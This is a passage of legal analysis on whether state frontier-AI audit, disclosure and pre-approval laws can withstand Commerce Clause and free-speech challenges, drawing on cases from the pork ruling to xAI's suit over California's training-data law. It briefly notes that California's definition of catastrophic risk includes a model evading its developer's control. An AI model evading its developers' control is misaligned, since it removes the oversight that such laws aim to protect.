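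Two trade groups, the National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation, sued. They estimated that compliance would raise farmers' production costs by 9.2 percent, or more than $13 a pig, and that producers would have to spend between $290 million and $348 million to rebuild housing and make up for lost productivity. They also alleged that even farmers who did not want to sell in California would have to comply, because processors cut up each pig and send the parts to buyers nationwide. The lower courts dismissed the case before anyone had presented evidence, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether California's law violated the Constitution if these claims were true.

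The producers conceded that Proposition 12 did not discriminate, but argued for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote for the Court, reread *Healy* and similar cases as about protectionism, because each state had tied local prices to prices elsewhere to take away outsiders' competitive advantages. He also pointed out that the producers' rule would cover many ordinary laws, such as state income taxes, which lead people to move, and environmental laws, which influence where companies build factories.

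The justices divided over the burden test on two separate questions.

| Justices | Can courts weigh this law's costs against its benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Uphold the dismissal |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back |

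Six justices thought that courts could do the weighing, and five thought that the producers had described a substantial burden. Only four held both views, so the producers lost 5 to 4. Perault and Ramaswamy write that the four dissenters would have invalidated the law, but Chief Justice John Roberts would only have sent the case back for a lower court to reconsider.

The four justices who found no substantial burden relied on the choices open to producers. A producer could give all its pigs more space, keep pork for California separate from the rest, or stop selling in California. If some producers left, others could take their place. Gorsuch wrote that the dormant Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not any company's preferred way of operating in it.

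These votes might give an AI developer one argument against a state law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett refused to weigh costs against benefits because California's main interest was moral, and she saw no way to compare cruelty with dollars. A frontier AI law aims to prevent deaths and property damage, which courts are more used to comparing with costs. If she accepted that difference, then judging by the 2023 votes, five justices might be willing to weigh a burdensome AI law's costs against its benefits.

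Courts would then have to consider the state's interest in safety, which is a much better justification than Arizona had for its cantaloupe order. Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI notes in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* that the Court in *Pike* distinguished that order from safety legislation, a field in which it has long accepted local regulation. He called the commerce-clause argument against the best-known state AI laws "legally meritless", but a month later, in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), he softened that to "legally dubious".

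### What remains of the limit on outside control

The Court did not overrule *Healy* or *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) in the pork case. *Edgar* concerned an Illinois statute that let a state official review corporate takeover offers, including offers made wholly outside Illinois to people with no connection to the state. Four justices found the statute invalid because it directly regulated those transactions, and a majority found that its nationwide reach was an excessive burden under *Pike*. Gorsuch distinguished that statute from Proposition 12, which covers only products that companies choose to sell in California.

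In the same footnote, Gorsuch suggested that the rule in *Edgar* may have come from the Constitution's "horizontal separation of powers" among the states rather than from the Commerce Clause. A contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy asks which provision of the Constitution contains such a rule. Scholars do not agree on the answer. The law review article *Bounded Extraterritoriality* describes the doctrine as unclear in both basis and application, and proposes treating it as part of the relationship among the states.

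Despite this uncertainty, a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law two years later for controlling conduct outside the state. The law prohibited makers of generic and off-patent drugs from imposing excessive price increases on drugs that reached consumers in Minnesota. A trade group challenged it in *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), decided by the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states. None of the group's drug makers were Minnesota companies, and neither were the three largest wholesalers. The state conceded that it could penalize a Colorado manufacturer for the price it charged a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later ended up in Minnesota.

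Minnesota lost because of that concession. The judges held that the state was controlling the price of a sale between two out-of-state parties, which the Supreme Court still prohibited. They did not also require that the law discriminate against out-of-state businesses. They upheld a preliminary injunction that had paused the law during the lawsuit. The court refused to reconsider in August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025). The trial court entered final judgment in November based on an agreement between the parties, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025).

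Other courts have disagreed about similar laws. In 2018 the Fourth Circuit struck down a Maryland drug-price law on much the same reasoning. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices*, a federal district court in Illinois refused to block that state's version in 2025 because it did not think the law breached the limit on controlling conduct outside the state. The Eighth Circuit's decision does not bind federal courts in Illinois, where a challenge to the country's only frontier audit requirement would most likely begin.

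Many scholars think little remains of the extraterritoriality limit. Brannon Denning subtitled his Cato Institute article "Extraterritoriality Is Dead, Long Live the Dormant Commerce Clause" (Denning, 2023, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*). Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, note that the Supreme Court has not applied the limit in recent decades. Some opponents of state regulation also acknowledge the trend, though they regret it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) describes a "significant retreat" by the courts. *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a legal memo from the American Innovators Network, an industry group for start-ups, accepts that a law's practical effects in other states are not enough on their own to invalidate it.

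Frontier audit laws do not set prices, so they fall outside the narrow version of the rule that the Eighth Circuit applied. The decision's reasoning about supply chains is the part most useful to AI developers. Suppose a company in Washington state licenses a model to a software firm in Texas, which builds a product and sells it in New York. Perault and Ramaswamy object that New York's RAISE Act, in the version they examined, could apply to the Washington company because someone else had deployed its model in New York. The Washington company would then be in much the same position as the Colorado drug maker. A legislature can reduce this risk by limiting the law's duties to developers that offer their models in the state themselves or through a partner authorized to do so.

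### One model for the whole country

Perault and Ramaswamy's broader argument against state regulation of AI development has four steps:

1. A company trains a model once, often in a state other than the one that wants to regulate it.
2. The company cannot make a different version, or follow a different safety process, for each state.
3. One state's rule therefore governs the whole country.
4. The Constitution does not allow a single state to do that.

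The claim that a model is trained only once is mostly right, but it does not distinguish models from pigs, which are also raised only once. A farmer cannot give a pig more space for only the share of its meat that will be sold in California. The claim is less true of models, because developers keep modifying them after release and can add some safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, when the models are used. It is most accurate for rules about how a company protects a model's weights or tests for dangerous abilities during training.

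A company could treat Illinois differently by training a separate model for it, which would be very expensive, or by blocking users there, which would be much cheaper. Blocking users is the sort of choice the pork producers had. Goldsmith and Volokh (2023), in *State Regulation of Online Behavior*, argue that the validity of state internet rules should generally depend on geolocation, meaning a service's ability to tell which state a user is in. Their test, as quoted in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, a reply to their article, requires the method to be reliable and inexpensive. If a company can find out where its users are, it can apply each state's rules to that state's users or refuse to serve them. After the pork decision, Goldsmith and Volokh wrote in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2023) that it supported their argument. An essay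 on the Harvard Law Review blog likewise finds that recent Supreme Court decisions recognize that modern platforms can adapt to each state's law.

Perault and Ramaswamy reply that users can easily get around such blocks, and that a company could still face liability if someone used its model in New York against its wishes. A statute can deal with this by excusing companies that make reasonable efforts to keep users out.

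Open models are a harder case because a company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot keep the model out of a particular state. It can stop publishing weights, but then people in every state lose access to them. Under the reasoning of the four justices who saw no substantial burden in the pork case, open release might be just another preferred way of doing business. Perault and Ramaswamy anticipate this answer and point out that two successive presidential administrations have supported open models.

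Roberts's opinion helps them more. He was especially troubled that Proposition 12 would force even farmers who did not want to sell in California to comply. A company that offers its model only through its own service has a weaker complaint than those farmers, because it can stop offering the service in the state. An open-model developer has much the same complaint as the farmers, so it may be the best placed to challenge a state development rule. But Illinois's audit requirement covers only large developers, so a small open-model company would have nothing to challenge there, and Perault and Ramaswamy's concern for start-ups has little bearing on it.

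A company may apply one state's rule nationwide because a single process is cheaper, not because the state requires it to. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought this distinction was unrealistic in the pork case because California's market was too large for many producers to leave. Gorsuch answered that judging state laws by market size would give voters in small states more power to regulate sales than voters in large ones.

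The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI is more closely tied to interstate commerce than pork is. This is a plausible description of the industry, but the pork producers also described a single national market in which one state's rule would reach almost every farm, and the Court still ruled against them.

All nine justices rejected a general rule that would have supported the final step of the argument. Gorsuch started instead from the assumption that companies that choose to sell in several states must normally follow each state's laws. A state can therefore reply that it is only setting a condition for selling to its own residents, which the company is free to refuse. This reply is strong for models the company sells in the state, but weaker when the state makes demands about models that nobody there can buy or use.

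A developer could still challenge the law under the burden test, and specific cost figures would help its case more than general complaints about compliance. The pork producers alleged a cost increase of 9.2 percent. On a hypothetical $2 billion training program, the same percentage would be $184 million. A yearly review of records and controls is unlikely to cost close to that much, but an order to retrain a model might.

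Who pays for compliance also matters. The pork producers had not shown that consumers outside California would bear the cost of the state's rule. An AI company that charges the same price everywhere would spread the cost of an Illinois audit among customers in all 50 states. Perault and Ramaswamy add that many people use AI models for free, so companies may have no price to raise for those users and might withdraw free access instead. A court would want evidence that an audit requirement was likely to have that effect.

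As for the benefits, critics argue that safety protocols and audits do little to make anyone safer. Bullock regards this as a policy judgment that courts should leave to legislatures. Even if a court did examine how well audits work, it could strike down a law under *Pike* only if the burden were clearly excessive relative to the benefit, not just somewhat larger.

Several participants in this debate have clients or investments at stake. In Andreessen Horowitz's newsletter *The Dormant Commerce Clause Explained*, the appellate lawyer William Jay discusses how the doctrine applies to California's SB 53 and other AI laws. Jay also represented the drug makers in the Minnesota case (Association for Accessible Medicines, *Brief of Appellee*, 2024). The federal government took up the theory in a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Jed Stiglitz,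 who directs the Center for Law and AI at Cornell University, told Axios that the core of the argument the order seemed to invoke requires discrimination against other states (*Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court*, 2025). As of December 2025, Bullock knew of no company that had challenged the most notable state AI laws in court.

### Headquarters, data center and customers

The company from the earlier example has its headquarters in California, trains its model in Texas and sells to residents of a third state where it has no staff or equipment. The table gives the estimated risk that a court would strike down each requirement under the dormant Commerce Clause, assuming the statute treats local and outside companies alike.

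| Requirement | California (headquarters) | Texas (training) | Third state (customers only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Very low | Very low | Low |
| Compliance audit | Low | Low | Low to moderate |
| Adequacy assessment | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Approval before release | Low | Moderate | Low for sales in the state; high for sales elsewhere |
| Approval before training | Low | Low | Moderate as a condition of sale; high as a direct ban |

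California has the strongest case because it would be regulating people who work there and decisions they make there. Even Kavanaugh, who gave the most critical account of Proposition 12, accepted that each state may regulate production within its own borders as it sees fit. If California refused to approve a model, customers in Nevada would lose it too, just as out-of-state customers lose a product when a state stops a factory from making it. However, California could not safely let its own residents use the model while forbidding its sale to Nevadans.

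Texas can claim similar authority over what happens in the data center. It could require an outside check of the building's security or consent before a training run begins there, and it could send officials to enforce the rule. Its position is weaker if it tries to control the model's release. Managers in California would be deciding whether to sell to a customer in Illinois, and Texas would be interfering in that sale only because the model was trained on Texas servers. That begins to resemble the takeover statute in *Edgar*. The company could also avoid Texas's rules by training its next model somewhere else.

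The third state depends almost entirely on its power over sales to its residents. A disclosure duty imposes little on the company. A compliance audit is more intrusive, but the pork case provides a partial precedent. California was drafting regulations that would let private certifiers, like those that already vouch for organic food, confirm that pork met its standards, which would presumably require someone to check farms in other states. The justices mentioned certification without concern, but they did not approve it, because nobody had asked them to rule on it.

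The burden of an adequacy assessment depends on what happens when the company disagrees with the assessor. If the company only has to explain why it disagrees, a court may see little more than an expensive audit. If rejecting the assessor's advice could cost the company its right to sell in the state, it might have to change the model for everyone or leave the state. The justices who saw no substantial burden in the pork case might accept even that choice, while the dissenters would probably want to weigh the burden against the law's benefits.

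A requirement of approval before release is defensible if it covers only the third state's own market. The Supreme Court has said since the nineteenth century that a state may exclude goods it considers harmful if it does not discriminate against out-of-state sellers. The requirement would face other constitutional objections, but under the Commerce Clause it resembles a ban on fireworks or horsemeat.

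Whether a state can require its approval before a model is trained elsewhere depends heavily on the statute's wording. A statute could ban the sale in the state of any model whose developer trained it without the state's consent. This would follow the pattern of Proposition 12, but it would give the state a much larger role in decisions made elsewhere. A statute could instead bar any company with customers in the state from training any frontier model without consent. That would cover a research model that never leaves the company's laboratory in Texas, so the state would be directly regulating conduct in Texas.

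Audits can raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A developer's framework usually covers unreleased models, so an auditor working under the third state's law may examine a model that nobody in that state can use. The state could reply that a stolen or uncontrolled model might harm its residents wherever the company kept it. In the pork case, Gorsuch cited an older rule that a state may not prosecute an outsider for conduct elsewhere unless the conduct causes harm within the state or is meant to. He did not explain how that rule applies to a risk that might never lead to harm.

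Kavanaugh also suggested an argument based on the Constitution's requirement that each state give "Full Faith and Credit" to the laws of the others. The pork producers said that Ohio expressly allowed farming methods that California's rule forbade, and Kavanaugh thought this might have made California's rule invalid for Ohio farms. If Texas passed a law expressly allowing companies to train models without outside approval, a developer could make the same argument against the third state. Kavanaugh took no position on whether the argument would succeed, and no other justice joined his opinion.

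### When two states demand incompatible audits

If several states required audits, the burden on developers would mostly be duplicated work. A developer subject to two such laws might have to hire two auditors, answer the same questions twice and publish two reports. That would cost money, but the company could comply with both laws. Companies can often comply even with rules that look contradictory. If one state required a developer to keep the same auditor for three years and another required a new auditor every year, the company could hire a separate auditor for each state.

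Compliance audits are especially unlikely to conflict, because both auditors would compare the company's conduct with the same framework. Assessments and approvals are more likely to conflict, because each state can apply its own standard of safety. Suppose one state approves a model only if an outside laboratory has received a full copy of the weights for testing. A second state refuses to approve any model whose weights have ever left the developer's servers, because copies are easier to steal. The company cannot satisfy both states with the same model, so it must train a second one or give up one of the markets.

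The closest precedent is *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring trucks to have a different type of mudguard from those required elsewhere. The mudguards cost $30 or more per vehicle, which the trucking companies could have afforded. But a truck entering Illinois from a state with a different rule might have had to stop for two to four hours to change them, and the work could be dangerous.

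A developer facing conflicting approval rules would compare its model to one of those trucks, since the same model serves customers in every state. The states would answer that nobody has to stop a model at the border and refit it, and that the company can block users in one state. Gorsuch treated the trucking cases as a special category for interstate transportation, writing that "Pigs are not trucks or trains." Courts have not decided whether AI models belong in that category. Goldsmith and Volokh note that the Supreme Court has not applied a separate test for inconsistent state regulations in recent decades, so the developer would probably have to rely on *Pike*.

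Under *Pike*, a court would examine the burden and benefits of the challenged rule, and whether that state could have protected its residents with less effect elsewhere. It would not simply strike down both rules. In the example, the state that demands a copy of the weights could instead let the laboratory run its tests on the developer's own servers, so its rule would be more vulnerable than the other state's rule against copying.

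States can also remove conflicts themselves, as New York did when it amended its RAISE Act and came "neatly into alignment" with California, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. States that adopt audit requirements could likewise agree to accept one another's audits. A developer challenging a conflict in court would need to show that one exists, and it cannot cite a second audit law as long as Illinois is the only state with a mandatory audit.

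## Free-speech limits on required disclosure and prior approval

The First Amendment binds Congress as well as every state, so a developer could raise a free-speech objection against California, against a state where it has only customers, or against a federal licensing law. Unlike a Commerce Clause objection, a free-speech objection is no weaker when a state regulates companies based there, and Congress cannot remove it by authorizing the state's law.

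Laws on outside checks can affect speech in two ways. They can make a developer say something, for instance by requiring it to publish a risk assessment. They can also keep a developer from releasing a model, which the developer may argue is a restraint on speech. That argument depends largely on whether a model is speech.

### Is a model speech?

Describing a model is plainly speech. A framework or transparency report is a written statement, and as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, a government that compels a company to publish information about its products regulates the company's speech. It is harder to say whether training or releasing a model is speech.

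Developers would probably begin with two cases about computer code. The first arose in the 1990s, when federal export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, to get a license before posting his encryption program's source code online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code can be expression, because programmers use it to explain ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. But the panel stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. Its opinion was no longer binding precedent once the full court agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the full court ruled.

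*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) remains good law, but it gives developers only limited help. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did when run, not any idea it conveyed. Courts review rules aimed at a program's function under intermediate scrutiny, a test that governments often pass.

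Model weights look more like Corley's program than Bernstein's. Bernstein's code could teach a reader how his encryption worked, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way, and people download weights mainly to run the model. A developer could reply that nobody reads the data in a music file either, and that the First Amendment protects the file because of the music it plays. The dispute would then be about the model's output rather than the model itself.

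*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas social media laws, gives some support to developers' free-speech arguments. The Court wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, even though algorithms do much of the sorting. A developer similarly decides what its model should refuse to say and trains it accordingly. However, the majority left open whether a feed that responds only to users' behavior is expression. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett questioned whether a human being has made any expressive choice when a company leaves the judgment to an AI tool.

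A trial judge faced the question more directly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A Florida mother blamed a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the words were speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. That right could matter in a challenge to an approval requirement, because users lose access to a blocked model regardless of who the speaker is. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had reviewed her order.

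The Supreme Court has not decided whether weights are speech, whether training is, or whose speech a chatbot's answer would be.

### Three tests for compelled statements

A required report is speech regardless of how courts answer those questions, so the outcome of a challenge depends mainly on how strictly a court reviews the requirement. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three tests.

| Test | Where it applies | What the law must satisfy |
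|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | Purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | It reasonably relates to a substantial state interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Other commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

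The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let the state require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Courts uphold most disclosure laws under this test but few laws of any kind under strict scrutiny.

Courts used to review most factual disclosures by businesses under the lenient *Zauderer* standard. That became less certain in 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply it in *NIFLA v. Becerra* to a California law requiring pregnancy centers to post notices about services that included abortion, partly because abortion is controversial. Companies have since argued that scientific disputes also make a disclosure controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit let Berkeley require phone shops to warn customers about radiation. But as Sokhansanj and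 Arnold note, courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as sharply about the risks of frontier models.

### When a required report becomes an opinion

The Ninth Circuit blocked two California reporting requirements in 2024. One, in AB 587, required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how their terms of service dealt with hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to give statistics on the posts they had flagged. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) counts at least 161 separate disclosures.

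In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that these reports were not commercial speech. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024), the court reasoned that a company had to restate its practices in categories the state had chosen, which revealed its views on hate speech or misinformation. The judges accepted that a company's existing terms and policies may be commercial speech, but they treated its "opinions about and reasons for those policies" differently. X did not appeal over a separate duty to post its terms of service, and that duty stayed in force.

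*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law on children's use of online services. Before launching a new service that children were likely to use, a company had to assess whether it might expose them to harmful content and write a plan to reduce that risk. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies "opine on and mitigate" the risk. This process closely resembles writing a frontier AI framework. But the risk in that case was that children would see certain speech, so the state was in effect using companies to censor it. The court suggested that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable.

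The Ninth Circuit tested that suggestion on November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report how climate change might harm their finances. The court treated different parts of these laws very differently, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026):

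- **A company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys.** These figures are commercial speech, because they are facts about its operations that matter to investors. The requirement likely passes intermediate scrutiny, and the court credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.
- **Emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties.** The link to the company's own business is too loose for these figures to be commercial speech, and the requirement likely fails strict scrutiny.
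- **Climate-related financial risk.** These reports are not commercial speech either, and SB 261 is likely unconstitutional in its entirety.

The holding on financial risk matters most for frontier AI. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that SB 261 required companies to predict uncertain events, such as future lawsuits and legislation, and to judge how climate change should influence their strategy. In the court's view, companies had to make subjective judgments on a politically contested subject and express them within a framework the state prescribed.

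Judge Mark Bennett, who had also joined the opinion in *X Corp.*, would have gone further and blocked all of SB 253. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* summarizes his dissent as arguing that emissions data do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. On that view, very few of the disclosures in frontier AI laws would count as commercial speech.

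All three decisions came before any trial, so they rest on predictions about which side was likely to win. They bind federal courts in California and eight other western states, but not those in New York or Illinois.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available in California to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk and since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets and was too vague.

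On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court for the Central District of California refused to block the law. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. For example, a customer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to eliminate biased data and thereby influence what xAI's models say. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a labor group that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulated the models' output.

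Bernal was inclined to think that the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. xAI had not shown that it was likely to win under intermediate scrutiny, but Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that it would, because later evidence might show that the summaries do little for consumers or that the law requires more than necessary. He also found that xAI was unlikely to succeed on vagueness, given the statute's list of topics.

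xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. In a brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, compared the summaries to ingredient labels and urged the Ninth Circuit to apply *Zauderer*. At the hearing on November 18, the judges seemed skeptical of xAI's case and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. At that point, Bernal's order was still the only ruling on whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

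Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company on appeal could undermine California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, even though none of them concerns training data. Even a win for California under intermediate scrutiny would give developers stronger grounds to sue than a win under *Zauderer*. A narrow win for California would settle less about these laws, because a summary of training data is much more clearly factual than an assessment of catastrophic risk.

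### Is a risk assessment fact or opinion?

A published risk assessment usually contains both. Here are three statements that a developer might make about a new model:

1. We ran 40 tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons, and it exceeded our threshold in three.
2. The chance that the model will contribute to a catastrophe this year is below 1 in 10,000.
3. The remaining risk is acceptable.

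The first statement resembles a company's report of its own emissions, and a state can probably require it. The second is a forecast, like those SB 261 requires, and the third is a value judgment. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, which will often include all three kinds of statement.

California has a better defense for SB 53 than it had for SB 261. Under SB 53, a developer describes its own product in its own words and sets its own danger thresholds. Most of the framework is also a statement of existing policy, which *X Corp.* suggests may be commercial speech. The harms, such as mass murder, are less contested than hate speech. But the legal definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. A developer that regards that danger as science fiction could argue that California is making it treat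 a contested theory as a serious possibility.

Another weak point is the link between the disclosures and a commercial transaction. Knowing a developer's precautions against biological weapons does little to help someone choose a writing assistant, because the likely victims of an attack are strangers to the buyer. California could instead argue that the disclosures inform investors, as it did with emissions. Someone buying shares in a developer has good reason to care whether its model might cause a billion-dollar disaster.

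If a court applied strict scrutiny, the state could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would have more trouble showing that no less restrictive measure would protect people. In *Sanchez*, the court said that California could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. Similarly, a state that could not require risk assessments might impose security standards or test models itself. Those measures would compel less speech, though developers might find them more intrusive than writing a report.

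### Confidential reports and auditors' reports

Some duties, such as the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that California and Illinois require, make a company report to an agency but not to the public. Governments have long collected tax returns and accident reports in much the same way. But confidentiality does not remove the First Amendment issue. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court applied strict scrutiny even though the required assessments were confidential.

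Confidentiality could make the state's case harder in one respect. Courts have treated disclosures as commercial speech because they inform buyers or investors, and a report that neither group sees doesn't inform them. *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the drug-price decision that the judges mentioned at xAI's hearing, helps the state only partly because the reports in that case were not fully confidential. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology explains that the drug companies reported to an agency, which then published whatever was not a trade secret. A state might do best to defend a fully confidential report as ordinary information-gathering by a regulator and to keep its contents factual.

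The auditor writes and signs the audit report, so its criticisms do not become the developer's speech just because the developer paid for it. Hiring the auditor and opening the records are mostly conduct rather than speech. The speech objection is strongest when the developer must publish the result, as Illinois requires. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court blocked a California order that required a utility to include a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. A developer could argue that being required to post an auditor's criticism on its own website is similar.

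The comparison is imperfect because the newsletter came from a critic with its own agenda, while an auditor reports mainly on whether the developer did what it promised, which is a fairly factual matter. The developer can also publish a reply. SB 253 requires outside assurance of companies' emissions reports, so the reporting that survived in *Sanchez* includes an outside check, although the court's reasoning centered on the disclosures themselves. The state could largely avoid the problem by having the auditor file the report with an agency that publishes it. Illinois also requires a high-level summary of the findings, which is more troublesome if the developer has to restate the auditor's criticism in its own words.

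An adequacy assessment is easier to challenge, because whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgment. The assessor is free to express that opinion, but a rule that made the developer publish it would raise the objection from the utility case more strongly. Requiring the developer to tell a regulator which recommendations it has adopted compels it to state facts, while requiring it to explain publicly why it thinks the remaining risk is worth taking compels it to state an opinion.

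Auditors may have free-speech claims of their own, since an audit consists largely of speech and California's AB 1405 will require some auditors to register. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate, less protected category, but it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. A registration rule based on independence and procedure should therefore be fairly safe, though a rule about what auditors may conclude would not be.

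### Approval as a prior restraint

A prior restraint is an official order or licensing system that stops speech before it occurs. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional because they silence speech before anyone has proved it unlawful. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government claimed that publication would endanger national security.

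The presumption is not absolute. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a theater owner had shown a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the state's system lacked three safeguards:

- The censor, not the exhibitor, must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected.
- The censor may hold up the film only for a short, fixed period before going to court.
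- The court must decide promptly.

An AI approval law with these safeguards might give an agency 30 days to review a model. If the agency did nothing in that time, the developer could release it. To stop the release, the agency would have to sue and convince a judge that the model was too dangerous, and the judge would have to rule quickly. That is nearly the reverse of drug approval, where the company bears the burden of proof. The safeguards would also put time pressure on safety testing, because a judge might have to weigh disputed evidence about biological weapons within weeks.

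A state's best reply is that these free-speech limits don't apply because it is licensing a product. The Food and Drug Administration does not restrain speech when it refuses to approve a drug, nor do aviation officials when they ground an aircraft. On this view, a frontier model is a powerful machine that can write software, operate other computers and carry out long tasks, and the fact that it can also produce text does not exempt it from safety rules.

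A developer would answer that models, unlike drugs, produce speech. The strength of that answer depends on why the state may refuse approval. If the state may refuse because thieves could easily copy the weights, the rule concerns security and has little to do with expression. If it may refuse because the model breaks into computer networks on its own, the rule concerns what the model does. But if it may refuse because of what the model tells people, the rule regulates content, and calling the model a product may not help the state defend it. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar defense in 2026, when California argued that its ban on punishing workers who skip certain employer meetings regulated conduct. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California's “Captive Audience” Meeting Ban on Hold* explains that the court applied strict scrutiny because the law applied only when employers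 expressed opinions on politics or religion.

Instructions for making a biological weapon are the hardest case. The state could rely on *Corley* and argue that it objects to the help the instructions give a criminal, not to the ideas in them. It could also cite a 1979 case in which a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped that case after similar information appeared elsewhere. But the order covered one article, while a refusal to approve a model would also block every poem, translation and legal explanation it might write. A court would probably ask why the developer could not filter out the dangerous answers and release the rest.

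If approval depended only on security and other criteria unrelated to content, the state might not have to follow the full *Freedman* procedure. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit system for large park events without requiring the city to go to court over each refusal, because the system did not depend on what anyone planned to say. Officials still needed clear standards, and applicants needed a way to challenge a refusal in court.

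The speech objection is weaker for approval before training than for approval before release. A training run communicates nothing to the public, and the developer does not yet know what the finished model will output. A developer could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, and argue that large-scale computing plays the same role for AI. But the newspapers were undoubtedly going to print speech, and a court would first have to accept that a model's output deserves similar protection. A state where a developer has only customers therefore faces a greater Commerce Clause risk if it requires approval before training, and a greater First Amendment risk if it requires approval before release.

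### How drafting changes the result

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require disclosure of facts rather than judgments, tie disclosures to products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. The table applies that advice and the prior-restraint cases to the four requirements.

| Requirement | More vulnerable version | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
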